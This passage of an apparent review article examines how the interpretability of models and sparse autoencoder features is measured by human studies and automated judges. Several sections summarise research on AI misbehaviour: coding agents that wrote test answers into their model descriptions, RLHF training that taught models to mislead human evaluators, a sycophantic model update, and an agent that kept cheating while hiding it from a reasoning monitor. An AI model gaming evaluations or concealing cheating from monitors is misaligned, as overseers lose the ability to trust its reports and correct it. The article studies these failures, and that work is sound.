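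Even then, accuracy can vary. In the alien experiments, people were significantly less accurate when they had to say whether changing one fact would affect a recommendation than when they had to predict the recommendation itself. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* also suggests that some kinds of complexity may improve accuracy by making people think more carefully. In that case, the tree that people use fastest would not be the one they use most accurately. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) tested the hypothesis that people would be slower and less accurate when a prediction required more operations.

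A simple solution would be to give every wrong answer a score of zero, as if the person had run out of time. Suppose people take 10 seconds on one tree and are right 85 per cent of the time, and take 12 seconds on another and are right 99 per cent of the time. With a cap of 60 seconds, the original scores are 50 and 48, so the first tree scores higher. If wrong answers score zero and take as long as right ones, the scores become 42.5 and 47.5, and the second tree scores higher. The right penalty for an error depends on the purpose, and for a mushroom picker it should probably be large.

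### Gaussian-process searches in other fields

Using a Gaussian process to choose the next trial is a form of Bayesian optimisation, which researchers also use with people for other purposes. Vázquez-Lema, Mosqueira-Rey and colleagues (2024), in *Segmentation, Classification and Interpretation of Breast Cancer Medical Images*, describe an earlier system that adjusted animations by showing people examples and asking for feedback. Another system used physiological measurements to search for the walking rhythm that took the least energy, so it didn't depend on people being able to judge the result.

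Some later systems let people contribute more than a score. In *Explaining Bayesian Optimization by Shapley Values Facilitates Human-AI Collaboration*, Rodemann, Croppi and colleagues (2024) personalised a wearable robotic device that supports the back. Their system explained why it proposed each setting, and users could step in when a proposal didn't make sense. The results suggested that people who saw the explanations came closer to the best settings than those who didn't. In *LILO* (2025), people write feedback in ordinary words, and a language model turns it into numerical goals for the search. With this kind of feedback, someone who took 30 seconds on a tree could explain that the questions were easy but two features had confusing names, which the response time alone would not reveal.

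Vázquez-Lema and colleagues used a pathologist's judgement to choose between neural networks that classified breast cancers from tissue images. Their search for accurate networks, using Bayesian optimisation, produced three that were each right 38 per cent of the time. The pathologist then graded pictures showing which parts of an image had mattered to each network, from 0 if the highlighted area was outside the tissue to 5 if it matched relevant areas such as the tumour. For one image, the pathologist gave one network a 3 and the other two a 1. The network the researchers chose had better-placed highlights than the original.

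This is a useful way to find networks that attend to the right things, but the grades don't show whether the pathologist understood the networks. The researchers had rejected two other explanation methods because their highlights were inconsistent, scattered or outside the tissue. Because the networks were so inaccurate, some of those highlights may have correctly shown what the networks were using. As with the heat maps of X-rays, a high grade is evidence that an explanation is plausible, but not that it is faithful to the network.

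### Larger and changing collections of models

Any search of this kind can find only models in its collection. In 2018, Lage and colleagues built theirs by training decision trees with random settings, but newer algorithms can list every small decision tree that performs close to the best possible, a collection called the Rashomon set. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) presents a faster way to produce this set and points out that its trees can be very different despite performing about equally well.

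The collection can be very large. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) examined 160,000 decision trees for choosing the quality of streamed video. Their accuracy ranged only from 90.6 to 90.9 per cent, and more than 95 per cent of them had between 19 and 21 end points, partly because the method that listed them penalises extra end points. Accuracy and size were little help in choosing between the trees, so people's judgement could have made a difference, but the researchers used two language models to compare them instead.

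*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) recommends showing people the Rashomon set so that they can look for problems and add their own requirements. It describes involving people as "arguably the hardest open problem in interpretable machine learning". Nobody can read 160,000 trees, but a Gaussian process could make predictions for all of them after a few quizzes, if it had a good enough measure of similarity between trees.

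A search can also create new models. In *Agentic-imodels*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) had AI coding agents write new types of model and improve them using two scores, one for accuracy and one for how well a language model could answer questions about each model from its printed description. The agents produced 467 models in nine runs, many of them better than existing methods on both scores. But some models had the answers to the test questions written into their descriptions, and scored much lower on new questions. Others printed a simplified formula but used a more precise one to make predictions. This couldn't have happened in the mushroom study, where the search only chose between existing trees and people saw the actual tree. Singh and colleagues say it is unclear how well the question-answering score reflects what people find interpretable.

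In *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation (ML-PIE)*, Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2021) had users give feedback while an algorithm searched for a model. The algorithm evolves mathematical formulas by repeatedly modifying the better ones. Meanwhile, the user sees two formulas at a time and clicks on the more interpretable one. A neural network learns from these clicks, and its estimates influence which formulas the algorithm keeps. Because the user judges formulas that the search has just produced, they don't spend effort on kinds it no longer produces. At the end, the user gets a range of formulas and can decide how much accuracy to give up for a more interpretable one, without setting a threshold beforehand.

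In experiments with 61 participants and two datasets, people tended to prefer these formulas to ones found with a general measure of interpretability. The estimates the algorithm learned could also differ greatly between users. If decision trees are similar, averaging the response times of seven people could select a tree that suits none of them particularly well.

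## Can a measure of interpretability be learned from people's answers?

Lage and colleagues used people's response times to find one decision tree for one dataset, and a new dataset would have needed new quizzes. A learned measure could be reused. People answer questions about a sample of models, an algorithm finds which model features are associated with good answers, and the resulting score also applies to models nobody has been quizzed on.

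### A formula that scores formulas

Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, learned a measure of interpretability for mathematical formulas from people's answers. A formula such as 2x₁ + sin(x₂) can serve as a model by predicting an outcome from the values of its variables. The researchers generated 1,000 random formulas from up to four variables, some constants and eight operations, including powers, square roots, sines and cosines. They then put a quiz online that gave each person eight questions, each with four possible answers.

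Half of the questions tested simulatability by asking for a formula's output or its graph. One asked for the value of (5x₁ + 1)/cos(x₂ − 3.14) when x₁ is 8 and x₂ is 6.28. The numerator is 41 and the cosine is almost exactly −1, so the answer is −41. The other questions were meant to test decomposability, and asked how a formula behaves as one variable changes. For example, one asked whether 5√sin(x − 3.14) is bounded and always defined for x from −1 to 1. It is bounded but not always defined, because the sine is negative for positive x and so has no real square root. Lipton's idea of decomposability was broader, since he wanted each part of a model to have an intuitive meaning, which a variable called x₁ lacks.

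The researchers recruited people by emailing university departments and posting on Reddit and Twitter. In about 35 days, 334 people gave 2,672 answers and rated their confidence in each from 1 to 4. A formula's interpretability was the share of correct answers multiplied by the average confidence, rescaled from 0 to 1. This measure gives 50 per cent both to a formula that everyone gets right with only half confidence and to one that everyone is certain about but half get wrong, although a doctor would much rather rely on the first.

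Most of the 1,000 formulas had too few answers to score individually, so Virgolin and colleagues described each one by four numbers and merged the answers for formulas that shared all four. After they dropped groups with fewer than ten answers, they had 73 data points. They fitted a linear model to these and got

$$\text{score} = 79.1 - 0.2\,\ell - 0.5\,n_o - 3.4\,n_{na} - 4.5\,n_c$$

Here ℓ is the formula's size, counting every variable, constant and operation. The formula has n_o operations, of which n_na are not arithmetic, such as sines. It has n_c consecutive compositions, where one non-arithmetic operation acts directly on the result of another.

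An arithmetic formula with nine symbols, four of them operations, scores 79.1 − 1.8 − 2.0 = 75.3. The formula sin(cos(x)) has three symbols, but two are non-arithmetic operations, one inside the other. If this nesting is one composition, the score is 79.1 − 0.6 − 1.0 − 6.8 − 4.5 = 66.2. The 2020 paper does not define exactly how to count compositions. A later paper by the same group describes the count as the length of the longest chain, which would make it two here and lower the score to 61.7. Either way, the shorter formula scores worse, whereas a count of symbols alone would rank it higher.

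Adding a variable to a sum lowers the score by 0.9 points, because it adds two symbols and one operation. Taking the sine of a variable lowers it by 4.1 points, and putting another function directly around that sine lowers it by at least 8.6 more. Similarly, Lage and colleagues found in their alien experiments that new concepts slowed people down far more than extra lines did.

To test the fit, Virgolin and colleagues repeatedly left out one of the 73 points and predicted it from the other 72. The model explained a little over half of the variation between the points (test R² = 0.545), with an average error of 26 per cent. Each point is an average over at least ten answers, so the score would predict one person's performance on one formula less accurately. It also gives the same value to formulas with the same four counts, even if one is a familiar equation and the other a jumble.

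The score may be least reliable for long formulas. An arithmetic formula with 29 symbols and 14 operations gets 66.3, slightly above the highest score sin(cos(x)) can get. Some people would agree with this ranking, but a linear score subtracts the same amount for the fourteenth operation as for the second, even if the fourteenth is harder to follow.

### Searching with the learned score

The researchers then used the score in an algorithm that evolves formulas. It started with 1,000 random formulas and produced 100 generations by combining and changing the better ones. Both versions of the algorithm selected for low error, but one also selected for a high learned score and the other for few symbols. Each version returned a range of formulas, from the most accurate to the simplest by its own measure. The researchers ran both versions 50 times on each of 13 regression datasets, five artificial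 and eight real.

Near the accurate end of the range, the version with the learned score had significantly lower training error than the version that minimised size on every dataset except one. On new data, its error was significantly lower for nine datasets. In predicting how much energy buildings need for cooling, for example, its training error was about 10 per cent of the variance in the outcome, compared with 15 per cent for the other version. Its formulas were often longer, but they had fewer non-arithmetic operations and less nesting of those operations.

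These results show that the learned score is a good search objective, but not much about whether it measures interpretability. Virgolin and colleagues think the accuracy improved because a score with four ingredients lets a greater variety of formulas survive than a score with one. A score with the wrong four ingredients might have had the same benefit. The researchers judged the evolved formulas "arguably more interpretable" from examples, and did not repeat the quiz using those formulas. The search could also use exponentials and logarithms, which had not been in the survey, so it's unclear whether the weights were right for all the new formulas. The group's software, *pyNSGP*, offers the learned score as an option but still minimises size by default.

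### A separate measure for each person

In 2021, Virgolin and colleagues designed ML-PIE to learn from one user's choices between pairs of formulas, because people may not all find the same things hard. Its neural network gives each formula a score from −1 to 1, using inputs similar to those of the 2020 formula plus the number of constants and the number of different variables.

The network only has to put formulas in the right order. If it gives two formulas the scores s₁ and s₂, training reduces the loss

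$$L = l\,(s_1 - s_2)$$

where l is −1 if the user chose the first formula and 1 if the user chose the second. Suppose the scores are 0.2 and 0.5, and the user picks the first formula. The loss is then 0.3, and training lowers it by raising the first score and lowering the second. Unlike the Bradley–Terry model, this loss does not treat choices as probabilities. The scores therefore don't indicate how often the user would choose one formula over the other.

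To save the user's time, the system asks about the formulas whose scores are most uncertain. It calculates each score ten times, randomly switching off about a quarter of the network's units each time, and takes the standard deviation of the results. A formula whose scores range from 0.30 to 0.34 is probably not worth asking about, while one whose scores range from −0.2 to 0.6 is. Before the questions begin, the researchers briefly train the network on the 2020 formula's scores for 100 random formulas.

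The 61 participants were engineering students in Italy and Sweden. They completed 49 searches on house prices in Boston and 45 on German credit decisions, each taking about ten minutes. In about half of the searches, the student gave at least 100 answers.

To see how far the students' measures differed, Virgolin and colleagues had each student's network rank about 9,000 formulas from all the searches. They compared the rankings with a normalised Spearman footrule:

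$$F = \frac{3}{r^2}\sum_{i=1}^{r} |R_i - S_i|$$

Here r is the number of formulas (assumed to be even), and R_i and S_i are the positions of formula i in the two rankings. F is 0 for identical rankings, about 1 for unrelated ones and 1.5 for reversed ones. If two rankings of four formulas differ only in the order of the top two, those two formulas are each one place apart, so F is 3/16 × 2, or about 0.38.

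On average, two students' rankings differed by about 0.13. In a list of 9,000, a typical formula was therefore about 390 places higher or lower in one ranking than in the other. The students' rankings differed on average from the 2020 formula's by about 0.2 (roughly 600 places) and from a ranking by size by about 0.25 (roughly 750 places). The students therefore mostly agreed with one another, although some pairs disagreed strongly.

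It is hard to say how much of this reflects the students themselves. All the networks had the same initial training on the 2020 formula, which would make them more alike. But the networks are partly random and each was then trained on different formulas, so two networks trained by the same student would differ too. If each student had completed the same search twice, the researchers could have subtracted this noise from the differences between students.

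At the end, the students compared formulas from their own search with similarly accurate ones from searches that had used the 2020 score or minimised size, without knowing which search had produced each formula. For fairly simple formulas they had no clear preference. For more complex ones, they preferred the personalised formulas to those found with the 2020 score by a margin of about 15 per cent on the Boston data and 10 per cent on the German data. They also preferred the personalised formulas to those found by minimising size by about 20 per cent on the Boston data, but preferred the latter by about 7 per cent on the German data, where even the more complex formulas tended to be simple sums. The researchers call the overall preference "only marginal". They also point out that the students were not experts in house prices or credit and never learned what the variables meant. Someone who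 knew that one variable was an applicant's sex might have judged the formulas differently.

A follow-up with real users was less favourable. Nadizar, Rovito and colleagues found in *An Analysis of the Ingredients for Learning Interpretable Symbolic Regression Models* that people who had given little feedback tended to prefer predefined models to the ones made for them. The researchers suggest collecting feedback for longer. But Rovito (2024) describes the same experiments, with 42 students, in *Genetic Programming Across Domains*, and writes there that a user is unlikely to spend hours giving feedback.

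The follow-up changed how formulas are described to the network, so that the method could work for other models, such as decision trees. The simplest description counts how often each operation and variable occurs. A more detailed one records what is in every position. With seven operations, 13 variables and formulas up to four levels deep, the first needs 24 numbers and the second needs 315 (15 possible positions times 21 things that could be in each). Only the detailed description can represent a preference for, say, keeping logarithms out of the inner parts of a formula, but the network needs more answers to learn from it. Nadizar and colleagues found that asking about the most uncertain formulas, which had worked well in 2021, worked for the larger descriptions only with much more feedback.

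Starting with examples that need no human judgement can reduce the number of answers needed. Rovito describes training the network on equations from Feynman's physics lectures, each paired with a longer version made by random changes, on the assumption that the longer one is less interpretable. This assumption is sensible for randomly changed equations, but it teaches the network that longer means worse before the user has expressed any opinion, which would be a bad start for the doctors who prefer longer trees.

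### A reward model for image prototypes

Another learned measure scores part of an image classifier. A prototypical part network, or ProtoPNet, recognises a bird by comparing parts of a photograph with prototypes, patches taken from its training images. It might classify a bird as a cardinal because one part of the photograph closely matches a prototype of a cardinal's crest. This reasoning is easy to follow if the prototypes are crests and wings, but the network often learns prototypes that match a patch of sky, or both the head and the wing.

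Li, Netzorg and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Prototypical Visual Explanations with Reward Reweighing, Reselection, and Retraining*, collected human ratings of 700 pairs of a bird photograph and a prototype. Online workers saw which area of the photograph the prototype responded to, and rated the pair from 1 to 5. The researchers told them to start from how much of the area overlapped the bird, then add or subtract a point depending on how characteristic the body part was. Six workers rated each pair, and the researchers used the average.

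They paired 500 of these ratings to make about 49,000 comparisons, leaving out pairs whose ratings differed by less than half a point. A reward model trained on these comparisons ranked new pairs correctly 90.1 per cent of the time. That is a good result, but leaving out close pairs makes the task easier. The task includes few borderline cases, where people's idea of a good prototype is vaguest.

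The reward model then helps to change the network in three steps. In reweighing, each prototype with a fairly low average reward moves so as to increase

$$\sum_i \frac{r_i}{100\,d_i^2 + 1}$$

where r_i is the predicted reward for the prototype on image i and d_i is its distance from the closest patch in that image. Suppose d² falls from 0.02 to 0.01. If the reward is 0.8, the image's contribution rises from 0.27 to 0.40, but if the reward is 0.2, it rises only from 0.07 to 0.10. The prototype therefore moves mainly towards patches in images where its reward is high.

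Reweighing can't fix a prototype that matches the sky, because the patches closest to it are also sky. In the second step, reselection, the algorithm replaces such prototypes with randomly chosen patches from images of the same species, accepting a patch only if its average reward is high enough. For the VGG-19 network, this replaced 384 of 2,000 prototypes. The last step retrains the network with its original objective so that the rest of it can adjust to the new prototypes.

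Accuracy in the VGG-19 network fell from 77.6 to 50.4 per cent after the first two steps, then rose to 79.6 per cent after retraining. Five of the six networks ended up slightly more accurate than before. Across the six, the average reward rose from 0.47 to 0.60. The share of a prototype's strongest response that fell on the bird, weighted by strength, rose from 73 to 87 per cent. The method also improved accuracy and reward on photographs of cars and in two newer kinds of prototype network.

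With 100 ratings, the reward model ranked 69.5 per cent of pairs correctly, and the accuracy of the combined networks fell from 82.9 to 77.7 per cent. The combined networks matched the original accuracy only once the reward model had about 300 ratings.

ProtoPNet uses its prototypes to classify images, so better prototypes change the model itself, not just a description of it. But Li and colleagues did not ask people to rate the new prototypes. The higher reward is weak evidence of improvement, because the algorithm had selected prototypes for high reward. The overlap with the bird is a more independent check, though the workers' instructions were also mostly to look for this overlap.

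The reward model scores a prototype on one image at a time, so it can't detect when a prototype matches a head in one photograph and a wing in the next. It also doesn't detect overlap between prototypes, and several with high rewards ended up on the same part of an image. Li and colleagues mention that some useful features, such as texture and contrast, may look confusing to people. A reward model would penalise these features, making the prototypes more plausible but removing information the network could have used.

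### What strong optimisation does to a learned measure

A learned measure is most accurate for models like the ones people judged. An algorithm that searches hard for a high score will eventually find models unlike those, and some will score highly because the measure is wrong about them. This is called reward-model overoptimisation, and researchers have studied it mostly in language models.

Because human labels are expensive, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used one large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the "true" reward. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, then optimised a language model to score highly on them. As optimisation continued, the smaller models' scores kept rising, but the true reward rose and then fell.

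One of their methods, called best-of-n, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. They measured how far this moves the language model from where it started by

$$d = \sqrt{\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}}$$

and found that the true reward roughly followed d(α − βd), where α and β depend on the reward model. As an illustration, let α be 1 and β be 0.25. The true reward is 0.83 with 10 answers, reaches its maximum of 1 with about 148, and falls to 0.95 with 1,000 and 0.38 with a million. Choosing from more answers helps up to a point and then makes the chosen answer worse. In their experiments, larger reward models and more training data made the problem less severe, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned very little.

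The 2020 formula is less exposed to this than a neural network would be. It uses only four counts, so a search can't exploit it with a clever arrangement of symbols, and every extra symbol lowers the score. The evolved formulas stayed short, with medians of about 7 to 13 symbols even near the accurate end of the range. But the 2020 formula ignores everything else about the formulas it scores. The reward model for prototypes takes whole images as input, so it can recognise a wing but can also be wrong in many more ways. A capable search can exploit any such error, as the coding agents in Singh and colleagues' experiment did when they wrote test answers into their models' descriptions.

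One possible remedy is to keep asking people about new models as the search finds them. ML-PIE does this, and Christiano and colleagues found that it mattered when training agents to play Pong. But asking people repeatedly makes the measure less convenient, since the main reason to learn one was to need people less. Another is to stop the search early, but without fresh judgements it's hard to know when the true score has started to fall.

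### When approval rewards convincing mistakes

Collecting more judgements won't help if the judgements are wrong. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human approval can cause such errors. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that Christiano and colleagues developed for robots and games. People had three to ten minutes to judge a language model's answers to questions about long texts, or its solutions to programming problems.

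After the training, people approved a larger share of the model's answers, but the share that was correct did not rise. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programming problems. The model had become better at defending wrong answers, for example by selecting or inventing evidence, and at writing faulty programs that passed people's simple tests.

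In a 2025 blog post, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll cast doubt on the size of this effect. They argued that bugs in the code had made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit, and they did not find the effect when they corrected one of the experiments. The original result is therefore best read as an example of what can happen when the reward is poor, not as an estimate of what ordinary training does.

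In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

Training a system to produce explanations that people rate as clear carries the same risk, because an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Scores based on people's performance are harder to raise with such explanations, and the 2020 quiz had the advantage that every question had a correct answer. Its weakness was that the score also included people's confidence, so a presentation that made them more confident but no more accurate would have raised it.

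### Training for legibility

Legibility training tries to make a model's answers easy to check by rewarding only those that are both correct and convincing. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested this on school mathematics problems. A large language model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, estimates whether each is correct.

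The prover has two roles, helpful and sneaky. In both, it earns a reward when the verifier accepts its solution, but the solution must be correct in the helpful role and wrong in the sneaky role. After each round, the researchers retrain the verifier on solutions from both roles, so it learns to reject the latest wrong solutions. The prover then has to make subtler mistakes in the sneaky role and clearer arguments in the helpful role.

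Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. People who checked solutions under time pressure also became more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions, even though the training had used no human judgements of clarity. They became less accurate on the sneaky prover's solutions, as one would expect if its mistakes were getting subtler. Training a prover only for correctness made its solutions harder for people to check. But the helpful prover solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correctness, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax.

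This partly addresses the worry about approval, because the helpful prover gets no reward for a convincing wrong solution. But training requires someone to know the right answers, which is easy for school mathematics and much harder for advice or research.

Explanations of small models are easier to check than most text, because anyone can run a decision tree or a formula and see what it predicts. A prover could describe the model, and a verifier could use the description to predict the model's outputs. A sneaky prover would instead try to write descriptions that make the verifier confidently wrong. Whether the winning descriptions suited people would still depend on how similar people are to the verifier.

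The choice of what to reward also matters when people or other models monitor a system by reading its reasoning. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) trained a coding agent that sometimes cheated on its tasks and often wrote in its reasoning that it would. When they penalised it for reasoning that looked like cheating, it cheated less at first. With more training, it kept cheating but stopped mentioning this in its reasoning. The penalty depended on how the reasoning looked to a monitor, so the agent could avoid it by changing what it wrote while still cheating. A learned measure of interpretability that scores only a model's description has the same weakness, unless something else checks the description against the model.

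## Can automated judges replace people?

People can check a description of a decision tree or a short formula, but a large neural network can have millions of parts that each need a description. Researchers therefore often have one language model write the descriptions and another test them. This produces an automated interpretability score, which measures how well a description of a feature inside a model predicts when that feature is active.

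### What a sparse autoencoder feature is

When a language model processes a text, it represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers called activations. A single one of these numbers often rises for several unrelated reasons, so it is hard to describe. A sparse autoencoder is a separate neural network that re-expresses the list as a sum of features, only a few of which are active at a time. It computes the strength of each feature, f, from the list, x, and then uses those strengths to reconstruct the list:

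$$f = \phi(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

Training sets the matrices W and the constants b, and the function φ helps to keep most of the strengths at zero. Each column of W_d is one feature's direction, so the reconstruction is a constant plus a sum of directions, each multiplied by its strength. Training minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda R(f)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on the strengths, weighted by λ. Some versions instead limit the number of active features.

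In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B. The autoencoders have 65,536 features, about 28 times the number of values in each activation vector. One example feature is active on words for round shapes, with a strength of 55.5 on "round" in a passage about a bowl and 16.75 on "cylindrical" in a passage about tubes.

The training objective doesn't require features to make sense to people. A feature for mathematics may split into separate features for algebra and geometry. A feature for words that start with S may also fail to respond to "short" because a feature for that particular word responds instead. This is called absorption, and training encourages it because the objective penalizes two active features more than one.

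### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

To score a feature, researchers show a language model some passages in which the feature is active, with the active words marked, and ask for a short description. Another language model, the judge, then uses the description to make predictions about new passages. In simulation, the judge predicts the feature's strength on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. In detection, it decides which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, it sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) traces simulation to work by Bills and colleagues in 2023 and the other two tests to Paulo and colleagues in 2025.

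Jin and colleagues' detection test for the round-shapes feature has 15 passages. Five mention something round, such as a crater or a watch bezel, and another mentions the eleventh round of a racing series. Suppose the feature is active only in the first five. If the judge picks four of these and the racing passage, it is right about 13 of the 15, an accuracy of 0.87. A judge that picked nothing would still score 10/15, or 0.67. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of active passages the judge accepts and the share of inactive passages it rejects. It gives the first judge (0.8 + 0.9)/2 = 0.85 and the second only 0.5, the level expected by chance.

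### Scoring units in vision models

In vision, researchers have automated the experiment in which people choose which of two images activates a unit more. Zimmermann and colleagues released the answers from their 2023 study, more than 130,000 in total, so that others could develop automated measures.

Klindt and colleagues computed a unit's interpretability index from the five images that activate it most. The more alike these images are on average, the higher the index. A unit that responds only to horses would score higher than one that responds to both cars and cats. They measured likeness with LPIPS, which compares how an image-recognition network represents two images.

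To check this against people, Klindt and colleagues had the program take the same test. It chose whichever of the two new images was closest to any of the nine reference images. In the early layers of one network, its agreement with people's choices reached 0.71 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Agreement was lower in later layers, so they focused the rest of their analysis on an early layer. The test supports the program's judgements of similarity more directly than it supports the index, which would still be high for a unit with five similar top images and erratic responses to everything else.

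Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, developed a more accurate measure, the Machine Interpretability Score. For each new image q, the program calculates how much more similar it is to the strongly activating reference images, E⁺, than to the weakly activating ones, E⁻:

$$\Delta(q) = s(q, E^+) - s(q, E^-)$$

where s is the average similarity. If q⁺ is the image that really activates the unit more and q⁻ is the other one, the probability of a correct choice is

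$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha\,(\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-))}}$$

A unit's score is the average of p over 20 pairs of images. The constant α adjusts the range of the scores to match people's, and the researchers set it using 5 per cent of the units that people had judged. For example, if α is 5, and Δ is 0.3 for the correct image and −0.1 for the other, the exponent is −2 and p is 0.88.

Across individual units, the score correlated at 0.80 with people's results. Only about 30 people had judged each unit, so their results were noisy, and the researchers estimate that even a perfect measure would have reached only 0.82. They then tested the score on units nobody had judged, giving 236 new participants the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units from each of two networks. As predicted, people did best on the high-scoring units, worse on randomly chosen ones and worst on the low-scoring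 ones. The correlation was 0.85, though a high correlation is easier to get when all the units have extreme scores.

This is good evidence because the researchers had the scores before the human answers. Automated scoring allowed them to compare more than 70 million units in 835 models, although people had judged only 767 units. Models that classified images more accurately tended to have less interpretable units.

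However, the score predicts success at choosing between extreme images, and people had done much worse with less extreme ones. The score also depends on human judgement, because the similarity program, DreamSim, was tuned to match people's judgements of which images look alike. Other programs may be poor substitutes for people, as Biessmann and Refiano found when they compared explanation methods.

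### How closely language-model judges agree with people

Checks against people have been much smaller for language-model features. Jin and colleagues asked three people to do the same task as the language models for 30 features. For each feature, each person studied examples, wrote a description and decided which of 15 new passages would activate it. Their decisions matched GPT-5-mini's 97.3 per cent of the time on average, so each person disagreed with it on about 12 of 450 passages. Two judges who each selected a third of the passages at random would agree 56 per cent of the time. Correcting for that level of chance agreement gives a Cohen's kappa of about 0.94.

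The scores for whole features agreed less closely, with an average correlation of 0.74 that ranged from 0.63 to 0.86 across the three people. With only 30 features, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9. Most features probably scored close to 1, since four of the five autoencoder designs averaged above 0.91, so a single passage could change the features' order. The best two designs differed by only 0.003, and this study is far too small to show that people would notice such a difference. Jin and colleagues say only that their new design did not significantly affect interpretability.

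Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, used a language model as a judge to rate from 1 to 5 how well a description explains the link between what activates a feature and what the feature does. For example, a feature might be active on words about cats and, when amplified, make the model being studied more likely to write "cute". To check the judge, two researchers who knew sparse autoencoders well rated 40 features without seeing its scores or each other's ratings. Their ratings had rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.78 with the judge's. On a yes-or-no judgement, one researcher agreed with the judge on 38 of the 40 features and the other on 37.

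These results are strong, but they come from only two experts and do not validate detection or fuzzing. The choice of judge may also matter. When Liu and colleagues had a second language model re-evaluate descriptions from a 250-feature experiment, the two models agreed on only 80.4 per cent of pass-or-fail decisions about the same kind of score.

Models may be better at comparing methods than at judging single features. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), four people and two AI models rated sets of images meant to show what each of 100 features responds to. The raters didn't know which of three methods had produced each set. The people and both models gave the highest scores to the same method.

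*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports that computed measures, such as how clear a feature's example images are, often outperformed the participants in user studies, and suggests that such measures can be more reliable than people. They may well be more consistent, but if a program detects a pattern that people miss, that doesn't show that people find the feature clear.

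### A rule that ignores the description

A judge's score is evidence about a description only if the judge needs the description to get that score. In a preprint dated October 2026, Chen found that simple rules could score very well without the description. The most striking example comes from fuzzing tests of 500 randomly chosen features of GPT-2 small, an early language model, on Neuronpedia, a website that stores features and their descriptions.

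The software had cut the active passages to 17 tokens around the point where the feature was strongest, so the peak was on the middle token in 91.3 per cent of them. As a result, the marks almost always included the middle token in active passages and almost never did in inactive ones. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language-model judges, which had the descriptions. Another rule used only the number of marks and reached 0.969, because inactive passages averaged 3.6 marks and active ones 1.9.

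Let q₊ be the share of active passages to which a rule answers "yes", and q₋ the share of inactive ones. Its balanced accuracy is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(q_+ + (1 - q_-)\big) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(q_+ - q_-)$$

If the marks followed the same pattern in both kinds of passage, any rule that used only the marks would produce "yes" equally often for both, so its balanced accuracy would be one half. Chen recommends marking inactive passages this way but has not tested it.

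The 0.979 figure is uncertain because Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks. Chen reconstructed them from the software's code and had to infer which version the site had used. If the software had instead placed the marks in inactive passages at random, the middle-token rule would score 0.880 and beat the judges in only 523 of 1,001 tests, which could easily be chance. The rule that counts marks doesn't depend on their positions.

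Simulation has a similar problem. In a dataset from OpenAI, the five passages that activate each neuron most come first. Predicting activity throughout those five and nowhere else gives a correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions. GPT-4's input did not include the order, so it could not have used this rule, and Chen thought of it only after looking at the data. But a judge could still get a respectable correlation by identifying the active passages without identifying which words in them matter.

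The language-model judges may not have used the shortcut in the fuzzing tests either. For each judge, the middle-token rule gave the wrong answer on only 16 passages in the sample, so only those could show whether the judge was following it. The judges were right about most of them, which suggests that they weren't following the rule, but 16 is a small number. When Chen trained a small model on the stored passages without any descriptions, it reached 83 per cent of the score it achieved with descriptions. Shortcuts like these could therefore be a serious problem for anyone who trains a judge on such data.

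Chen also tested whether the position of the peak affects how features rank, using 49 features and a judge called Jev. Jev's average score was 0.478 on the stored passages and 0.331 on passages cut at random positions. The two rankings were similar, with a correlation of 0.73, and Chen's pre-specified test did not show that the shortcut had changed the order. With one judge and 49 features, the test could have missed a moderate change.

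Jev is a commercial product, and its maker has not disclosed its design or training data. On the randomly cut passages, its score fell from 0.331 to 0.013 when Chen shuffled the descriptions, so it was clearly using the descriptions. Chen declares no affiliation with the company and presents Jev to show that a judge can pass this test, not to recommend the product. An open model, Llama-3.1-8B, also passed, scoring 0.194 with the right descriptions and 0.019 with shuffled ones.

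Detection tests have no marks, so the rules based on marks can't explain Jin and colleagues' results. But detection can still give a misleading score.

### Features that miss what they should respond to

A detection test mixes passages that activated the feature with others that are mostly unrelated. Few of these passages fit the description without activating the feature, so a feature that often fails to activate on text that fits its description can still get a high score.

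Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) looked for these failures directly in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They gave a language model 15 passages that activate a feature, such as passages that mention watermelons, and had it write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it. The model didn't see a description of the feature, so a bad description couldn't lower the measured sensitivity.

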